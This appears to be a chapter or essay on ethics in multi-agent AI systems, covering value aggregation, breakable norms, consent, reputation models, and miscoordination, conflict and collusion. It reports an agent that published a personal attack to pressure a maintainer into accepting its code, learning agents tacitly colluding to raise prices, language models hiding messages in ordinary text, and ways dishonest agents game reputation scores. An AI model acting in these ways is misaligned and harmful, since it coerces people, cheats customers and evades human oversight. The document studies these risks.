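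Chopra and Singh then define a whole system as ethical at a given time, by a given set of values, if its outcomes match those values. A system can therefore stop being ethical without anyone breaking a norm, for instance if a car manufacturer finds a permitted way to listen to passengers and sell advertising.

### A phone rings in the library

Murukannaiah and Singh describe Sam, whose phone chooses its own ringer setting. Sam is in a library when someone calls. The table gives invented scores for how well each setting suits the caller, Sam and the library, whose readers want quiet.

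| | Caller | Owner | Library | Total | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring loudly | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| Vibrate | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 1 |

A utilitarian would have the phone ring because that gives the greatest total utility, while an egalitarian would have it vibrate because that gives the smallest disparity. Singh's *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems* measures fairness as 1 divided by the disparity, which gives 0.11 for ringing and 1 for vibrating.

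The gap is a poor guide by itself, because a setting that gave everyone a score of 1 would have no gap even though all three parties would prefer vibration. The *maximin* rule, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, avoids this problem by choosing the option whose worst-off party does best. Here that option is vibration, whose lowest score is 4.

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) combines the total with concern for the worst-off. For each value at stake, it measures how far each option falls short of the best available result, as a fraction of the range between best and worst. It then uses both the sum of these shortfalls and the largest one.

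With only two settings and one value per party, every shortfall is either 0 or 1. Ringing falls short only for the library, so its shortfalls add up to 1. Vibrating falls short for both the caller and the owner, so its shortfalls add up to 2. The largest single shortfall is 1 in both cases, so the phone rings because ringing has the lower sum. This scoring counts the owner's loss of one point as much as the library's loss of five. If the library's interest gets double weight, the sums are equal, but ringing has the larger single shortfall, so the phone vibrates. The method is sensible, but whoever sets the weights has a lot of control over the result.

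Taking other people into account need not make people much worse off overall. Singh reports simulations in which agents used this kind of method to decide who could see their user's location. In a society with mixed attitudes to privacy, the average score was 1.36, compared with 1.29 when agents considered only their own user. The worst-off person's score rose from 0.58 to 0.77, while the best-off person's fell slightly, from 1.79 to 1.72. However, the agents were built to improve roughly what the simulation measured, so some success was to be expected.

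Agents can also be too considerate. Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022), in *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, assign scores to answering and ignoring calls. Answering a stranger's casual call scores −1.5 for the person called and 0.5 for the caller, and ignoring it scores 1.5 and −0.5. If only these two people are considered, a selfish agent and an agent that weighs both people equally would each ignore the call. An agent that counts only the other person's score would answer it, so cold callers would get through to everyone in a society of such agents.

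### Norms that agents can break

The library could block all phone signals. Chopra and Singh call this kind of control *regimentation*. A machine makes the rule impossible to break, as a guardrail does when it stops the phone assistant from cancelling too early. Under *regulation*, the library announces a rule and lets visitors and their agents decide whether to follow it. Chopra and Singh think real systems need both.

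A rule that people can break still helps hold them to account, because it gives one party the standing to demand an explanation from another. If Sam's phone rings because his wife needs urgent help, the library can ask why it rang, accept the answer and perhaps add an exception to its rule. If the library had blocked the signal instead, Sam would have missed the call.

Chopra and Singh's best example is a nurse who may not give a controlled drug without a doctor's prescription. A patient's heart stops, and the nurse gives the drug anyway. Nobody is likely to punish the nurse, who may even win praise, but the nurse still has to account for the decision. Accountability in this sense therefore differs from punishment. If accepting the penalty were enough, a prohibition would become permission for anyone willing to be penalized. Accountability also differs from keeping logs, since a hospital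 must answer to its patients for a leak of their records even if nobody can trace the attacker.

They would also let a regulator require a device that disables cars that lack a roadworthiness certificate, provided the owner could override it by declaring an emergency. Such an override would have let the woman in van Wynsberghe and Robbins's alcohol-lock example drive away from her violent partner and explain herself later.

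This arrangement works less well for software. A person who invents an emergency has to face whoever asks about it, but an agent feels no embarrassment and could break the same rule in a thousand libraries before anyone complained. Breakable norms are best where exceptions are legitimate and a mistake does little harm, while a guardrail is safer where a mistake is irreversible and good exceptions are rare.

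*Consent* can also make an action acceptable when it would otherwise infringe someone's rights. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe one account in which consent is a mental act, a choice the person makes, and another in which it is an act of communication that gives someone else permission. Courts usually decide afterwards whether someone consented, but an agent has to decide before it acts.

The two accounts of consent can give different answers when agents deal with each other. Suppose a phone company's agent asks for a customer's location history and the customer's assistant agrees. If consent is a mental act, the customer has not consented, because they never considered the question. If consent is communication, the agreement may be valid, provided the customer authorized the assistant to share such data. The second account is easier to put into software, but it could let a company collect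 "consent" from a million customers who never thought about the request.

One person also cannot consent for another. In an example from *Elessar*, a student, Frank, meets his uncle Harold in Times Square and wants his phone to share his location. Doing so would also reveal Harold's location, which Harold has forbidden Frank to share publicly. Frank's agent tells only Frank's mother, which keeps Frank's promise to her and respects Harold's wishes.

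### Dealing with agents that have other values

The organisers of EDIA asked in 2016 whether an agent should trust or cooperate with one built on different moral principles. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, point out that even a perfectly ethical agent would have to work with others that follow different ethical principles, or none. They describe an earlier system, Ethicaa, whose agents judge one another's behaviour by their own values, and suggest that these judgements could eventually provide a measure of trust.

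Shared values matter less than one might think. Suppose the phone assistant can gain its user £30 from a deal with a reseller's agent, but the user will lose £90 if the reseller breaks its word. If the probability that it keeps its word is *p*, the deal is worth making when

30*p* > 90(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 75%. The reseller's agent may care only about profit and still be reliable, and one that shares all the user's values may be incompetent. Values come in when the contract leaves something open, because the assistant then has to guess how the other agent will fill the gap. They also come in when the deal would harm a third party. An assistant should not help to cheat a small supplier just because its partner in the fraud is dependable.

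Agents that have never met need some way to estimate *p*, and a *reputation model* estimates it from other parties' reports. One simple model adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that an agent with no history starts at 50%:

score = (promises kept + 1) / (promises kept + promises broken + 2).

An agent that has kept 18 promises and broken 2 scores 19/22, or 86%, which is good enough for the deal above.

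A dishonest agent can cheat this model. If it has kept 2 promises and broken 8, it scores 25%, but it can raise this to 50% by returning under a new name, or to 72% by creating twenty fake customers to praise it. An agent with no record can honour 98 sales of £5 each to reach 99%, then take £2,000 for a phone it never sends and still score 98%. Dishonest agents can also post false complaints about their rivals.

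A better reputation model would count large transactions more heavily, accept reports only from parties to a real sale, and tie each agent to a principal who can't easily change their name. Even then, it isn't clear whose reputation the score describes. Ten thousand assistants may run on the same AI model, so one assistant's lie is some evidence about all of them, although different people instruct them.

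### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents whose goals differ but partly overlap fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

Researchers demonstrated miscoordination in an experiment with simulated driving. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. A separate model described the road to both from pictures. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 before this training.

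The researchers deliberately gave the two drivers incompatible habits, so the high failure rate is unsurprising and does not predict how often real cars would block an ambulance. But the experiment clearly shows a fault that nobody would find by testing either driver alone, since each followed its own convention. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, except when they have no time to communicate.

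They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could be made better for one party without making it worse for another. Suppose that every assistant in a city reserves three restaurant tables for Saturday so that its user can choose on the day. People struggle to book, while tables stand empty. Everyone would be better off if each assistant reserved only one table. But an assistant that did so alone would just give its own user less choice, so aligning each assistant more closely with its user would not help.

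A conflict between an agent and a person became well known in early 2026. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece by the bioethicist Adam Schiavi, describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent running on the OpenClaw platform. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a personal attack on its blog, presenting his routine decision as prejudice and trying to shame him into accepting the code. The person behind the agent later wrote to Shambaugh anonymously, saying that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

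This is one incident, and the anonymous owner had an obvious motive to blame the software. In the sociotechnical model's terms, though, the agent had imposed a sanction on a human. Sanctions support norms partly because imposing them takes effort or carries risk. A reader who scowls at a ringing phone, for example, risks an argument. An agent can write a thousand-word denunciation with almost no effort or risk, and the target may spend days answering it. Schiavi proposes that every agent should have a publicly named "human-of-record" who answers for what it does. This would have given Shambaugh someone to complain to. The rule would be harder to apply on Moltbook, a chatroom only for AI agents, where a post may react to many other agents' posts.

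Collusion can arise without any secret agreement. Suppose two phone networks let agents set their prices. A contract costs each network £10 a month to provide, and 1,000 customers choose the cheaper network, or split evenly if prices are equal.

| What the agents do | One network's monthly profit |
|---|---|
| Both charge £12 | 500 × £2 = £1,000 |
| Both charge £18 | 500 × £8 = £4,000 |
| It charges £17 while its rival charges £18 | 1,000 × £7 = £7,000 |

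An agent that undercuts its rival makes £7,000 in the first month. If the rival then drops its price to £12 and the agent has to match it, both make £1,000 a month from then on. After three months the agent has made £9,000, whereas it would have made £12,000 by staying at £18. Two agents that learn from their profits could each discover this by trial and error. Neither would have lied or broken an instruction, and both principals would be pleased, but their customers would together pay £6,000 a month more than they would at £12.

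Hammond and colleagues' case studies of collusion include one on pricing algorithms in the German petrol market and another on language models and steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text. Agents that could do this might collude even while people read everything they wrote. Researchers have begun to work on detection, and *Colosseum* (2026) examines how to audit cooperating agents for collusion.

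The evidence on interacting language-model agents consists of small experiments and a few striking incidents. It shows that these interactions can lead to failures, but gives little indication of how common the failures are. Hammond and colleagues observed in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare and that developers tested their systems in isolation.

### Whose values and whose norms?

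For the ringer example, *Elessar* based its simulated societies on a survey of 58 university students, 81% of them men. That sample is fine for trying out a method, but it would be a bad basis for deciding how much privacy everyone's phone should protect.

People's answers to hypothetical moral questions are poor predictors of what they do, so asking more people would not be enough. Murukannaiah and colleagues want agents to learn values by watching how their users behave and how others react. But behaviour also reflects pressure. Someone who always answers the boss's calls during dinner may be afraid of losing their job, and an agent that inferred that they prefer work to family would make things worse.

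People who know that an agent is adding up scores also have a reason to exaggerate. If the library reported a score of 10 for vibration instead of 5, the total for vibrating would rise from 14 to 19 and easily beat ringing. The caller could exaggerate too. Software that negotiates for its user could do this more skilfully than most people, and people without such software would lose out.

Deciding who sets the norms raises a similar problem. Chopra and Singh want stakeholders to negotiate them, and accept that each will promote its own agenda. A phone company can send lawyers to such a negotiation, but most of its customers don't have time to take part. Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, notes that people make decisions where power is unequal, and that building one moral doctrine into AI may impose it on people who reject it.

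Chopra and Singh's definition of an ethical system does not solve this, because it only compares outcomes with some set of values. By that definition, a society that values excluding foreigners, and does exclude them, is ethical from its own point of view. Chopra and Singh accept that two systems may each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's. They also say that studying systems "avoids the difficult problems of ethics", which seems too optimistic. The agent's job is easier because it can mostly follow the norms, but the people who write the norms still face those problems.

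A further objection is that applied AI ethics already studies whole social systems. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, treats the basic structure of society as a composite of sociotechnical systems and applies Rawls's principles of justice to the AI in them. Murukannaiah and Singh themselves suggest asking what biases affected the collection of an algorithm's data, and whether judges trust its recommendations too much. Researchers who audit risk scores routinely ask both questions.

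Chopra and Singh's own treatment of a lending case also supports the objection. A lender's algorithm rejects creditworthy Black applicants, although the lender has broken no rule and did not foresee this. Chopra and Singh would have the regulator call the lender to account, perhaps without blaming it, and then change the rules or require the lender to report its results every quarter. An applied ethicist would probably recommend much the same.

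The complaint that AI ethics looks at too little is fair of studies that examine a single fairness formula or a single dilemma, but not of the field as a whole. *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) makes a more specific proposal from multi-agent research, which is to address ethics by governing systems of many agents while also giving the agents principles to reason with. Unlike the lender's algorithm, a phone assistant that negotiates with a network's agent has to work out its obligations to that agent and whether the agent's claims are reliable. Its designers need norms precise enough for both programs to use, even though the programs act for parties with different aims.
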